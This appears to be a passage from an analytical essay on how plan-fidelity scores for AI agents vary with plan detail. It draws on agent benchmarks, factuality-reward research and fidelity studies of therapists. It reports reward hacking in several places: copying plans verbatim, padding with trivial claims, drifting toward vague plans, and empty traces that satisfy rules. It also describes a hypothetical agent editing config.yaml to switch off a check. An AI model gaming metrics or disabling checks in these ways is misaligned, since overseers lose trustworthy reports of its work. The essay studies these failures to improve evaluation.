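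Lu and colleagues' training setup limits the danger because it rewards adherence directly only in the first of three stages, when DeepSeek-V3 supplies the plans. The model in training can't make those plans vaguer, so it can raise its rating only by following them.

In the second stage, the model learns to write plans and has an indirect incentive to make them broad. DeepSeek-V3 rates each plan from 1 to 5 for correctness, executability and standard format. Executability means how clear and easy to follow the plan is, and the rating depends partly on whether the agent's actions matched the plan. A broad plan would do well on that match. But the rating also depends on the plan's clarity and whether its steps are reasonable, and executability is only one of three ratings within one of three parts of the reward, or about a ninth of the total if all carry equal weight. The third stage rewards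 only correct format and success at the task, so the incentive disappears.

Lu and colleagues also tried applying all the rewards at once while the model wrote its own plans throughout. This version comes closest to the worrying arrangement, because the model was rewarded for following its own plans. Average performance was 3.3% lower than with separate stages, which they attribute mainly to conflicts between the rewards. They don't report whether the plans became broader.

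The other evidence in the paper is thin. In the main training run, adherence rose sharply in the first stage and then slightly more, even though it no longer counted towards the reward. Either vaguer or better plans would produce that pattern. The one plan from a trained agent that Lu and colleagues print is specific. It directs the agent to a red ball in six steps, each a single action such as turning right or moving forward. But that environment offers only eight kinds of action, so single-action steps come naturally there, and a coding agent has much more room to write general plans.

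Models have gamed plan-based rewards in other ways. *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent that splits a question into sub-questions before searching. Part of its reward was the word overlap between each planned sub-question and the agent's reasoning at that step. After about 90 training steps, the agent was copying its plan word for word into its reasoning, and training collapsed. Giving full reward for any average overlap above 0.25 removed the advantage of copying, and training stayed stable.

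This shows that a model can learn to score well on an adherence measure without following its plan any better. It is a poor test of whether vagueness raises the score, though, because word overlap doesn't favour short, general plans. Qian and colleagues calculate overlap as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. A three-word sub-question whose words all appear in 40 words of reasoning therefore scores only 6/43, or 0.14.

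A closer parallel comes from training models to state facts accurately. If the reward is the share of a model's claims that are true, the model can raise it by making fewer and safer claims, much as an agent can follow a larger share of its plan by committing to less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, report that models rewarded only for factuality learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers. Their published comparison of rewards supports this less clearly. When they rewarded only the share of true claims, that share rose from 45% to 70%, but so did the average number of supported facts per answer, from 23.5 to 30. The answers became less relevant, and a judge preferred them to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. When they also rewarded the number of supported facts, the model added true but general statements that had less to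 do with the question.

The drift towards vague plans is therefore a prediction, and none of these experiments has shown it. The prediction is reasonable because the incentive follows directly from RecPro1 and models have exploited similar rewards. The drift could also happen without any training, since a developer who tries several planning prompts and keeps the one with the best adherence score will tend to pick the one that produces the broadest plans. In either case, logging the average number of calls per plan step alongside the adherence score would help to show whether the agent was getting more faithful or its plans were getting broader.

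## Why detailed plans penalize harmless variation, and how they can also hide omissions

Matching the date-parser run one-to-one against the ten-step plan leaves six differences: the second edit to dates.py, the test run after it, the two config.yaml calls, and the diff and linter steps that the agent skipped. Assume the project's full test suite also runs the linter, so call 11 ran it. A reviewer would then care only about the two config.yaml calls. The skipped diff matters only because it would have listed config.yaml among the changed files.

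Because the alignment score penalizes all six equally, it can rank a worse run above a better one. Suppose a second agent carries out all ten steps exactly, but also opens config.yaml and edits it to switch off an unrelated check. Two of its 12 calls have no match, so it scores 1 − 2/22, or 0.91. A third agent leaves config.yaml alone, but it needs a second edit and test run and skips the diff and the linter. It makes 10 calls and scores 1 − 4/20, or 0.80.

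### Five kinds of harmless variation

A variation is harmless if it changes nothing the plan's reader had reason to care about. Five kinds are common, and they lower different scores under one-to-one matching:

| Variation | Example with the detailed plan | Scores it lowers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry | Calls 7 and 8 | Call coverage, alignment |
| Reordering | Opening the test file before dates.py | All-or-nothing, alignment |
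| Substitution | Searching with a different tool | All four |
| Skipped step | No separate linter run | Step coverage, all-or-nothing, alignment |
| Extra read | Call 9, opening config.yaml | Call coverage, alignment |

A retry is harmless if the failed attempt left nothing behind, or if doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Rerunning a test is harmless, and so is a second edit that replaces the faulty lines of the first. But retrying a payment request that timed out may charge the customer twice, because the first request may have gone through. Some payment services avoid this by ignoring a second request with the same reference number, so an evaluator would have to compare the arguments of the two calls to tell whether the retry was harmless.

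Two steps can be done in either order if neither depends on anything the other changes. For example, it makes no difference which of two files an agent opens first, but the alignment score penalizes a swap twice. Order does matter when an agent backs up a database and deletes its old records. The live database ends up the same either way, but a backup made after the deletion lacks the deleted records.

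Using a different tool from the planned one is harmless if the substitute provides everything that later steps need and has the same side effects. Most search tools can replace one another. But if an agent deletes a customer's record with a direct database command instead of the company's own admin program, it bypasses the program's log of who deleted the record.

Skipping a step is harmless if its purpose had already been met and the agent had evidence of this, as when a plan includes installing a testing library that the agent finds is already installed. A skipped backup is harder to judge. A grader who looks only at the outcome will find no harm if the database update succeeds, because the outcome is the same with or without a backup. However, the backup was meant to protect against a failed update, and that purpose was unmet when the agent skipped it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026)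 applies the same reasoning to a medical agent that skips a required check for reasons not to give a treatment, and does not count the agent as correct even if its recommendation is right.

Extra reads are harmless if they change nothing and return nothing that the reader wanted to keep from the agent. Call 9 meets both conditions, and it matters only because call 10 followed it. Opening a file of passwords meets only the first, because the file stays the same but its contents end up in the model's context and possibly on another company's servers.

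An evaluator can't apply these tests using only the names of the calls. In a trace, repeating a payment looks like repeating a test run, and skipping a backup looks like skipping a redundant installation. The evaluator needs to know what each tool does and why each step was in the plan, but a detailed plan often lists actions without their purposes.

### Stuttering steps

Computer scientists who write formal specifications of software faced a version of this problem decades ago. In *Stuttering Steps*, Leslie Lamport compares a system's execution to a video in which each frame shows the system's state. A faster camera records the same state on more frames, but the system behaves the same, so the longer video should satisfy the same specification. A step that leaves the state unchanged is called a stuttering step.

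Allowing such steps lets a more detailed system satisfy a less detailed specification. Lamport's *Advanced Topics* argues that a clock showing hours, minutes and seconds should satisfy the specification of a clock showing only hours and minutes. The first clock takes 60 steps each minute, and 59 of them leave the hour and minute unchanged. A specification that required a new minute at every step would reject the first clock. Lamport dates this insight to 1983, when *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* introduced it.

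Two sequences of states are stuttering equivalent if they become the same when every run of identical states is collapsed into one. *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance* (Stephan Merz, 2026) gives the example of abbccca repeated forever and aaaabc repeated forever, which both collapse to abcabc and so on. Repeating abac forever is not equivalent to these, because it returns to a between b and c.

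This also affects how to word a rule. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for rules about sequences, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next". *On Relaxing Metric Information in Linear Temporal Logic* (2009) restates the known result that a rule in this language gives the same verdict on all stuttering-equivalent sequences exactly when it can be written without "next". For example, "after an edit, the agent eventually runs the test" allows any number of file reads between the edit and the test, while "the call right after an edit runs the test" allows none.

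Which calls can be excused under the principle depends on what counts as part of the state. Suppose the state of the date-parser run is only whether the date test would pass. It changes once, at call 7, when the second edit fixes the code. Every other call is a stuttering step, including the failed first edit, but so is the edit to config.yaml at call 10. If the state also includes the project's settings, call 10 changes the state and can no longer be excused.

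A specification in Lamport's sense doesn't restrict anything it leaves out. He compares it to the formula x + y = 1, which allows z to have any value. On this reading, a plan that never mentions config.yaml permits the agent to change that file.

The principle doesn't excuse the double payment if the evaluator compares states rather than calls, because a balance that goes from 100 to 90 to 80 is not equivalent to one that goes from 100 to 90. But if the evaluator collapses repeated calls, "pay, pay" becomes "pay" and the evaluator misses the second charge. *Events in Linear-Time Properties* describes a robot that must weigh a metal blank after picking it up and before putting it in a press. A variable records whether the magnet on the robot's arm is on, so an evaluator can define a pickup as the magnet switching on. Extra frames with the magnet on then don't count as extra pickups.

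The principle also does not excuse leaving out the weighing. It does, however, allow an agent to do nothing, because a system that stays in its first state forever takes only stuttering steps. Stephan Merz explained to a user of Lamport's specification language in October 2025 that the specification needs a separate condition to ensure progress. For a plan, this means requiring every step to happen before the trace ends.

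### How the all-or-nothing score falls with length

Suppose a plan has m steps and the agent's calls match each step with probability q, independently of the others. Expected step coverage is q, however long the plan is. If order causes no further failures, the probability of an all-or-nothing score of 1 is:

q × q × … × q = q^m

| Steps | q = 0.8 | q = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
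| 3 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

A ten-step plan would need a q of about 0.935 to have the same chance of full marks as a three-step plan with a q of 0.8. A q of 0.8 is plausible, since six-step plans with a q of 0.79 would produce the 24% that Oota and colleagues found for Qwen3.6-35B.

Part of the fall is fair, since a longer plan gives the agent more chances to leave something out. To separate the two parts, suppose the agent omits 2% of steps, and harmless variation prevents a match for 15% of the steps it carries out. Then q is 0.98 × 0.85, or 0.833. With three steps, 94% of runs carry out the whole plan and 58% get full marks. With ten steps, the figures are 82% and 16%, so most of the ten-step runs that score 0 have left nothing out.

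The score falls because a detailed plan has more requirements, not because it is divided into more items. If a broad step counts as matched only when the agent has done all four of its actions, three such steps are as hard to match as twelve single actions.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If an agent tends either to follow the whole plan or to abandon it early, failures cluster in a few runs and more runs get full marks. In the extreme case, where each run matches every step or none, a q of 0.8 gives an average score of 0.8 however long the plan is.

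### How trivial steps hide a serious omission

Step coverage has the opposite weakness. One omitted step lowers it by 1/m, so the same omission costs less in a longer plan.

Suppose an agent has a four-step plan for updating a customer database: back up the database, run the update, compare the record counts, and report the result. The agent skips the backup, so its step coverage is 3/4, or 0.75. If the plan also had 16 trivial steps, such as listing a directory and opening the instructions, and the agent carried them all out, step coverage would rise to 19/20, or 0.95, although there would still be no backup. With a pass mark of 0.9, a plan of ten or more steps can pass with any one step missing. The alignment score is even less sensitive to the omission, because one unmatched step lowers it by only 1/(m + n). If each completed step takes one call, adding the trivial steps raises this score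 from 0.86 to 0.97.

Researchers who check the accuracy of generated text found the same problem. A common method, FActScore, splits a text into small claims and reports the share that a trusted source supports. This score depends on how finely the text is split. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and got different FActScores. The methods produced averages of 20.0 to 42.3 claims per biography that matched the original sentences.

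*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that padding could exploit this kind of score. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats ten times that he is human can get a perfect score, and models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily scored above 80%. The paper's remedy is to remove claims that other claims already imply, then give more weight to claims that are hard to guess from obvious facts like the person's existence. The equivalent for plans would be to ignore steps that almost any run would satisfy.

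The problem persists despite that remedy. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be more accurate. One method rewards any supported claim, even one irrelevant to the question, and 36% of the biographies its model wrote contained such claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) also filters out trivially true sentences by checking each one against the question alone.

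Padding can also arise when developers reward individual steps of a model's reasoning. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward in which the average correctness of the steps counted for 40%. The models learned to split simple operations into too many small steps, because each easy step raised the average. In *Stop Summation* (2025), by contrast, part of the reward calculation penalized responses with more steps, and the model eventually wrote everything as one step. Models trained on plan fidelity could therefore drift towards more or less detailed plans, depending on the scoring formula.

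Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, prevent dilution by using the lowest step score instead of the average. When they trained models on medical questions with the average, the reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell. With the minimum, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 63.5% to 74.0%. But when each plan step is scored only as matched or unmatched, the minimum is 1 only if every step has a match. This is the all-or-nothing score without the order requirement, so it also penalizes harmless variation.

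A compromise is to take the minimum over only the important items. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on answers to 6,733 questions. The researchers had a language model remove or falsify the most important piece of information in each answer, changing as little else as possible. On open-ended questions, FActScore was 83.6 for the original answers, 83.6 with the key information missing and 78.8 with it falsified. They then had a model label the vital claims and flagged any answer in which at least one of them was wrong. For questions with a single answer, this flagged 90% of the falsified answers.

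It also flagged 45% of the original answers. On open-ended questions it flagged 53% of the originals, even though a larger share of their vital claims was correct (83%, against 73% for single-answer questions). Open-ended answers had more chances to fail because they averaged 11.3 vital claims, against 4.3 for the others. If errors were independent, it would have flagged roughly 88% of the open-ended originals and 75% of the single-answer ones. The lower actual rates suggest that errors cluster in certain answers. Taking the minimum over only the important items therefore helps only if there are few of them, and someone still has to decide which items are important.

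### Scoring rules instead of steps

Elkoussy and Perez avoid matching steps altogether. Their framework, AgentLTL, checks a trace against rules written in an extended form of linear temporal logic. Each rule has a weight, and the score is:

compliance = 1 − (weight of violated rules / weight of all rules)

An evaluator could write four rules for the date-parser task:

1. The agent runs the failing test before it first edits dates.py.
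2. A test run eventually follows every edit to dates.py.
3. The agent runs the full test suite before submitting.
4. The agent edits no file except dates.py.

The run breaks only the fourth rule, so it scores 0.75 if the rules are weighted equally. The list of broken rules shows that the change to config.yaml lowered the score. The second edit, the extra test run and the skipped diff don't affect it. A program can also enforce some rules during a run by checking each call before executing it, and such a check could have blocked the edit to config.yaml.

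In their main experiment, however, Elkoussy and Perez derived the rules from a detailed reference trace for each task. The tasks involved 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools, in patterns such as loops and branches. Six groups of rules covered the choice of branch, arguments given in the prompt, the overall order of calls, the order of particular pairs, the number of calls to each tool, and exact arguments. The order rule allows extra calls. But the paper defines the call-count rules as requiring an exact number, although a sample report in it requires only "at least three". If an evaluator derived rules this way from the detailed date-parser plan, the agent would fail the rule requiring exactly one edit, and would have failed it even without touching config.yaml.

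Some of the violations seem to have been harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. It also passed 95% of the checks on call counts and 96% of those on exact arguments, so it had mostly made the right calls with the right values. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many order violations in general to models that batch sequential calls or skip retrieval. Batching is harmless when the calls don't depend on one another. One out-of-order call could also count twice if it broke both an overall rule and a pairwise rule.

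When the researchers blocked calls that broke a rule and warned the model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compliance rose from 0.74 to 0.82, but its accuracy fell from 94% to 71%. The interruptions may have caused part of this fall. Gemma-4-31B's compliance rose from 0.79 to 0.96 and its accuracy from 51% to 91%. Blocking with warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models and raised average accuracy across all seven by about 2 percentage points.

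Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a 4-billion-parameter model. On the full set of tasks, the model's accuracy rose from 13% to 57% and its compliance from 0.56 to 0.78, while its average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. These gains can't be attributed to the rules alone, because compliance made up only half of the reward. The rest came from correct answers and similarity to the reference trace.

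Rules can hide omissions too, since an agent that never edits anything satisfies "a test run eventually follows every edit". In a separate experiment on questions about code, one rule required every file or function named in an answer to appear in something the agent had read. The answer "I don't know" passes because it names neither. When the prompt told models to answer only from what they had read, 92% of the Qwen3.5-397B traces that passed were refusals. On one nested-loop pattern, an untrained model averaged 0.96 for compliance across seven tasks by producing very short traces that never carried out the loop.

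AgentLTL therefore moves the problem from the number of steps to the choice and weighting of rules. Adding six trivial rules to the four for the date-parser run raises its score from 0.75 to 0.90. With only the original four, giving the fourth rule a weight of 5 and the others 1 lowers the score to 0.375, and leaving out the fourth rule raises it to 1. This is still an improvement, because a reviewer can object if the rule "edits no file except dates.py" is missing, whereas the effect of having ten steps instead of five is hard to see in a plan. But the evaluator must think of the rule before the run. Elkoussy and Perez expect experts to write the rules for real uses but don't study what happens when those experts make mistakes. Their rules also stay fixed during a run, so an agent that sensibly skips a branch because an earlier call returned nothing can still lose marks.

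## What measurements show about detail and fidelity scores

If an agent's calls match each plan step with a fixed probability q, an m-step plan gets full marks with probability q^m. Oota and colleagues published enough data to check this against real runs. They had three models write plans and then act in a generic loop on four benchmarks: the 134 household tasks of ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, 204 from WebArena, and 500 bug reports from real software projects in SWE-bench Verified. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

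A rule-based program gave each run an all-or-nothing score. It compared the intent and target of each plan step with those of the agent's actions, and looked for the best match that kept the plan's order. An attempted action counted even if it had no effect.

### Longer plans and lower scores

In all twelve pairings of model and benchmark, plans of more than ten steps got full marks less often than the shortest plans did. To see how much of this is arithmetic, one can work backwards from the results to q. If a share s of m-step plans gets full marks, then:

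q = s^(1/m)

Oota and colleagues don't report this rate. The table shows their percentages of runs with full marks, with the implied q in brackets. The q values assume that plans in the last four columns averaged 4.5, 6.5, 9 and 12 steps.

| Benchmark | Model | Shortest plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 53.3 | 36.7 (0.80) | 21.4 (0.79) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
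| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 66.7 | 36.5 (0.80) | 9.5 (0.70) | 1.2 (0.61) | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 91.7 | 49.6 (0.86) | 4.8 (0.63) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 73.3 | 39.2 (0.81) | 31.2 (0.84) | 10.0 (0.77) | 5.9 (0.79) |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 62.4 | 31.5 (0.77) | 17.9 (0.77) | 8.6 (0.76) | 4.2 (0.77) |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4-26B | 70.1 | 24.8 (0.73) | 13.4 (0.73) | 12.7 (0.80) | 11.3 (0.83) |
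| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 33.4 | 25.6 (0.74) | 15.5 (0.75) | 21.2 (0.84) | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B | 47.9 | 22.3 (0.72) | 13.6 (0.74) | 5.9 (0.73) | 3.6 (0.76) |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4-26B | 33.3 | 13.3 (0.64) | 4.1 (0.61) | 5.6 (0.73) | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 84.5 | 68.7 (0.92) | 64.1 (0.93) | 45.0 (0.92) | 24.7 (0.89) |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 65.9 | 59.1 (0.89) | 39.7 (0.87) | 18.4 (0.83) | 5.4 (0.78) |
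| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 76.1 | 65.9 (0.91) | 53.9 (0.91) | 52.3 (0.93) | 32.5 (0.91) |

Several of the zeros are based on very few plans. The paper's text also differs from its tables in places. The text gives an average WebArena plan length of 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but the table gives 5.1 to 6.7. The headline range for the other three benchmarks, 22% to 45% of runs with full marks, omits Gemma-4-26B's 12.1% on SWE-bench.

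On Mind2Web, a constant success rate per step would produce most of the fall in full marks beyond the shortest plans. DeepSeek-V4 got full marks on 39.2% of its four- and five-step plans. At the same rate per step, it would have got full marks on about 26%, 15% and 8% of plans in the next three length groups, and it actually did so on 31.2%, 10.0% and 5.9%. It did better on the shortest plans than this rate predicts, at about 0.90 per step if those plans averaged three steps. Qwen3.6-35B's rate per step barely changes with plan length.

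On ALFWorld, by contrast, Gemma-4-26B's per-step rate fell on longer plans. At a steady rate of 0.86, it would have got full marks on about 36% of its six- and seven-step plans, but it did so on only 4.8%. The assumed plan lengths can't explain the drop. Even if every plan in the 4–5 group had four steps and every plan in the 6–7 group had seven, the rate would still have fallen from 0.84 to 0.65. The zeros for longer plans add little evidence of a further drop, because even at 0.63 per step, only about 1.5% of nine-step plans would get full marks.

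A steady rate doesn't prove that steps fail independently. If failures cluster in certain runs, the long plans that get full marks come almost entirely from the other runs, so the calculated rate rises with length, as Gemma-4-26B's does on Mind2Web. If steps also get harder to match as plans get longer, the two effects could cancel and leave the rate steady.

### Why ALFWorld plans did worse than the arithmetic predicts

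One possible reason is that longer tasks had longer plans. In ALFWorld's expert demonstrations, examining an object under a lamp takes 3.8 steps on average, while putting two objects somewhere takes 8.7. Oota and colleagues print one plan in which the agent locates a pillow, takes it and puts it on the sofa, then does the same with a second pillow. The plan has six steps because there are two pillows, and it is no more detailed than a three-step plan for one pillow. Plan length is therefore only a rough proxy for detail in these results.

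Longer plans were also often of a different type. The models could write either a sequential plan, to be carried out one step at a time with revisions, or a hierarchical one, which breaks the task into subgoals and those into smaller actions. The generic loop didn't enforce either type. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B's sequential plans averaged 4.3 steps and got full marks 49.4% of the time. Its hierarchical plans averaged 10.0 steps and got full marks 0.8% of the time, compared with about 19% expected for plans of that length at the sequential plans' per-step rate.

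Plans of similar length can score differently depending on their type. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4's sequential plans averaged 4.1 steps and got full marks 56.6% of the time. Its predefined plans, which fix every step in advance, averaged 4.7 steps and got full marks 29.0% of the time. The extra 0.6 of a step would lower 56.6% only to about 52%. But the models chose the plan type to suit the task, so differences between tasks may explain the gap.

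The environment's limit of 24 actions may also have mattered. It allows nearly five actions per step of a five-step plan, but only 2.4 per step of a ten-step plan. ALFWorld doesn't tell the agent where objects are, so "go to the countertop" can take several visits. In one printed run, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it in a garbage can. It spent 16 of its 20 actions at the microwave and never reached the garbage can.

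Detail itself could also lower the rate, because a detailed plan for an unexplored house contains more guesses. For example, the step "find the tomato" works wherever the tomato is, but "open the fridge" is wrong if the tomato is on the countertop. The published results can't show how much each cause contributed.

### Completing more of the plan and scoring less

Oota and colleagues measured step coverage, which they call adherence, in a separate set of runs. Here a purpose-built program carried out each type of plan, and the models attempted every task with every type. The tasks were therefore the same for sequential, predefined and hierarchical plans, although the programs were not. The results for DeepSeek-V4 were:

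| Benchmark | Type of plan | Steps planned | Steps completed | Adherence | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | Sequential | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| ALFWorld | Predefined | 5.9 | 5.2 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld | Hierarchical | 13.1 | 10.4 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Mind2Web | Sequential | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Mind2Web | Predefined | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Mind2Web | Hierarchical | 4.8 | 2.6 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
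| SWE-bench | Sequential | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| SWE-bench | Predefined | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| SWE-bench | Hierarchical | 13.7 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

They also tested a fourth type, search, in which the agent tries several complete plans and keeps the best result. The number of "steps" planned equals the number of candidate plans, so adherence here seems to measure the share of those plans that the agent tried. It can't be compared with adherence for the other types.

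The clearest effect of detail is on SWE-bench. DeepSeek-V4 completed an average of 1.4 steps of its predefined plans and 2.0 steps of its hierarchical ones. Its adherence was still lower for the hierarchical plans (0.16 versus 0.30) because they averaged 13.7 steps, almost three times as many as the predefined plans. The 24-step limit allowed fewer than two tool calls per planned step, so completing a hierarchical plan was nearly impossible if many steps needed more than one call.

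The ALFWorld results are closer to what the simple formulas predict. The hierarchical plans had more than twice as many steps as the predefined ones, but adherence fell only from 0.87 to 0.81, while the share of fully completed plans fell from 58.7% to 37.1%. If each of 13 steps had an independent 0.81 chance of completion, only about 7% of plans would be complete, far fewer than the 37.1% observed. Unfinished steps must therefore cluster in certain runs, which could happen if an agent that runs out of actions leaves the rest of its plan undone.

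Sequential plans most likely get perfect scores because the agent can revise them as it goes. Their shortness doesn't seem to explain the scores, since predefined plans on SWE-bench had only one more step and their adherence was 0.30. Oota and colleagues attach a caveat to the sequential scores on SWE-bench. They instruct a language-model judge of adherence to compare the run with the revised plan and not to penalize valid revisions. If the completion figures follow the same rule, the agent can remove a step it hasn't done and keep a perfect score. On ALFWorld and SWE-bench, the average numbers of sequential steps planned and completed are identical, as they would be if no unfinished step ever stayed in the plan.

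In the date-parser run, the agent carried out eight of the detailed plan's ten steps, so its step coverage was 0.8. If it had revised the plan just before submitting, dropping the diff and linter steps, its coverage would have been 8/8, or 1, with the same 12 tool calls. Revision doesn't guarantee a perfect score, though, since sequential plans on Mind2Web reached only 0.80.

The programs also gave the models different instructions. On ALFWorld and SWE-bench, the prompts for carrying out predefined and hierarchical plans described each step as a hint, to be ignored if the task needed something else. The prompts for sequential plans had no such instruction. An agent that skipped an unnecessary step of a predefined plan therefore scored lower on adherence for following its prompt.

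Higher adherence often went with lower success. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 fixed 44% of bugs with hierarchical plans, which had an adherence of 0.16, and 40% with sequential plans, which had an adherence of 1.00. The adherence figures come from one seed and the success rates from three, but hierarchical plans succeeded more often than sequential ones for all three models on both SWE-bench and ALFWorld. On those benchmarks, anyone choosing between the two plan types by adherence would have picked the less successful one.

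On Mind2Web, sequential plans had higher adherence and slightly higher success for every model. Oota and colleagues point out that browser tasks often depend on earlier actions, so skipping one can make later ones impossible. A software fix, however, can work without several of the planned steps. How much adherence matters for success therefore depends partly on how many of the plan's steps the task requires.

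### Mistakes in the matching

Longer plans also give the scoring program more chances to be wrong. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's agreement with two human annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.31 and 0.34. That is about as good as the annotators' agreement with each other, 0.35, which is itself low. The annotators' agreement was 0.42 for Gemma-4-26B, 0.37 for DeepSeek-V4 and only 0.19 for Qwen3.6-35B, though just 18 runs came from Qwen. Because all the runs came from ALFWorld, the check provides little evidence about the scoring rules for websites and code.

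Matching errors compound just as an agent's omissions do. If the program failed to recognize 10% of steps at random, even an agent that carried out every step in order would get full marks on only 62% of plans averaging 4.5 steps and 28% of those averaging 12. The implied rates in the table therefore reflect both how often the agent carried out a step and how often the program recognized it.

People scoring fidelity may also make more mistakes when there are more errors to find. In *Frequency of Implementation Errors Negatively Affects Accuracy of Fidelity Data*, novice observers scored videos of people delivering a behavioural treatment who followed the procedure 40%, 80% or 100% of the time. The observers were less accurate when errors were more frequent. If this holds for agents, people will be least reliable on the runs with the most departures from the plan, and the same trace contains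 more departures when the plan is more detailed.

### Scoring the same behaviour in different ways

Behaviour analysts have run more controlled comparisons, because they often need to know whether a therapist delivered a treatment as designed. They film a session and have observers score the same recording by different methods, so a difference in scores can't come from a difference in what the therapist did.

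In *Comparing Multiple Methods to Measure Procedural Fidelity of Discrete-trial Instruction*, Bergmann and colleagues (2023) studied technicians teaching a child with autism. Discrete-trial instruction breaks a lesson into short trials that repeat the same components, such as giving an instruction, prompting an answer and rewarding it. Observers scored every component of every trial as correct or incorrect, and the researchers compared these scores with global scores, all-or-nothing scores, and ratings on three-point and five-point scales.

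A poster by Niland, Laddaga Gavidia and colleagues, *Only as good as the tools in our toolbox?*, appears to describe an earlier stage of the same project. Observers watched ten videos, with about 150 trials in total, of four technicians teaching a three-year-old girl to name objects and actions, and checked ten components per trial. They could apply the all-or-nothing rule by trial, counting a trial as correct only if the technician made no error in it, or by component, counting a component as correct only if the technician got it right on every trial.

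A hypothetical session of 15 trials shows how much the choice matters. Suppose all ten components apply to every trial and the technician makes five errors, each in a different trial:

| Scoring method | Errors in five different components | All five errors in prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each component of each trial | 145/150 = 97% | 145/150 = 97% |
| All-or-nothing by trial | 10/15 = 67% | 10/15 = 67% |
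| All-or-nothing by component | 5/10 = 50% | 9/10 = 90% |

The technician did 97% of the procedure correctly in both cases, but the all-or-nothing scores range from 50% to 90% depending on how the observer groups the actions and where the errors fall. In the second case, the technician prompted correctly in 10 of 15 trials. A supervisor who saw only the 97% would probably not suspect a problem with prompting.

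Diffley, Kubina and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching*, define global fidelity as the average across all components of a procedure. Citing Cook and colleagues, among others, they warn that global fidelity can rise without every component improving, and that performance can vary greatly between components. Similarly, an agent that carries out every step of a plan except the backup can still get a high average score.

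Bergmann and colleagues found that the accuracy of summary fidelity scores depended on whether they measured individual components or whole trials. For individual components, global scores and the three-point and five-point rating scales tended to overestimate fidelity and hide errors, while all-or-nothing scores were unlikely to hide them. For whole trials, global and five-point scores came close to the detailed scores, three-point scores were too high, and all-or-nothing scores were too low. The detailed method took the longest, and all-or-nothing scoring by trial was the quickest.

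Rating scales can hide errors because each point can cover a wide range. On the five-point scale that Niland and colleagues used, a 4 covers anything from 80% to 99%. A technician who got nine components completely right but prompting right in only 10 of 15 trials would average 4.8.

These studies support only part of the argument about agents' plans. The observers grouped the same actions into larger or smaller units, but the procedure's requirements stayed the same. This is like writing the detailed plan's ten actions as three numbered items. Replacing those actions with "find the fault" also changes which traces count as following the plan, and comparing scoring sheets doesn't test the effect of that change.

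The human studies also give some reason to distinguish between kinds of departure from a plan. Diffley and colleagues cite a review in which some interventions still worked when therapists followed the procedure only 50% or even 25% of the time. They also interviewed nine experts on Precision Teaching, a system in which teachers chart how quickly students perform a skill and adjust their teaching accordingly. The experts thought the system could tolerate some errors, but that teachers should never leave out a component completely. A single average can't show whether a teacher carried out a component imperfectly or omitted it.

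### The missing controlled comparison

None of these studies rewrites an agent's plan at several levels of detail and scores each version against the same trace. Oota and colleagues vary the plans, but the agent's behaviour varies with them. The studies of therapists hold behaviour fixed but don't vary what the procedure requires.

The tomato run shows a result such a comparison could produce. One of the agent's planned routes had six steps: go to the countertop, take the tomato, go to the microwave, heat the tomato, go to the garbage can, put the tomato in it. If attempts count, the agent carried out the first four, for a step coverage of 4/6, or 0.67. If the plan is rewritten as "heat the tomato, then throw it away", it has two steps and the same run scores 1/2, or 0.50. The detailed plan scores higher in this case because the part the agent left out makes up a third of its steps but half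 of the coarse plan's.

In another printed run, an agent had to put a pepper shaker in a drawer. Its hierarchical plan had two subgoals made up of five actions, and the agent completed all of them, so step coverage and the all-or-nothing score are both 1 whether the evaluator counts subgoals or actions. In the date-parser run, by contrast, both scores fall when the detailed plan replaces the coarse one.

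A proper experiment would need many traces and at least two kinds of rewritten plan, one that groups the same actions into fewer items and one that replaces them with broader goals. Scorers would have to use the same matching rule for every version, and ideally different people would score each version so that nobody carries over a judgment from the detailed plan to the coarse one. Some traces should contain known violations, such as the edit to config.yaml, because a score that stays the same across versions is of little use if it doesn't reflect the violation in any of them.

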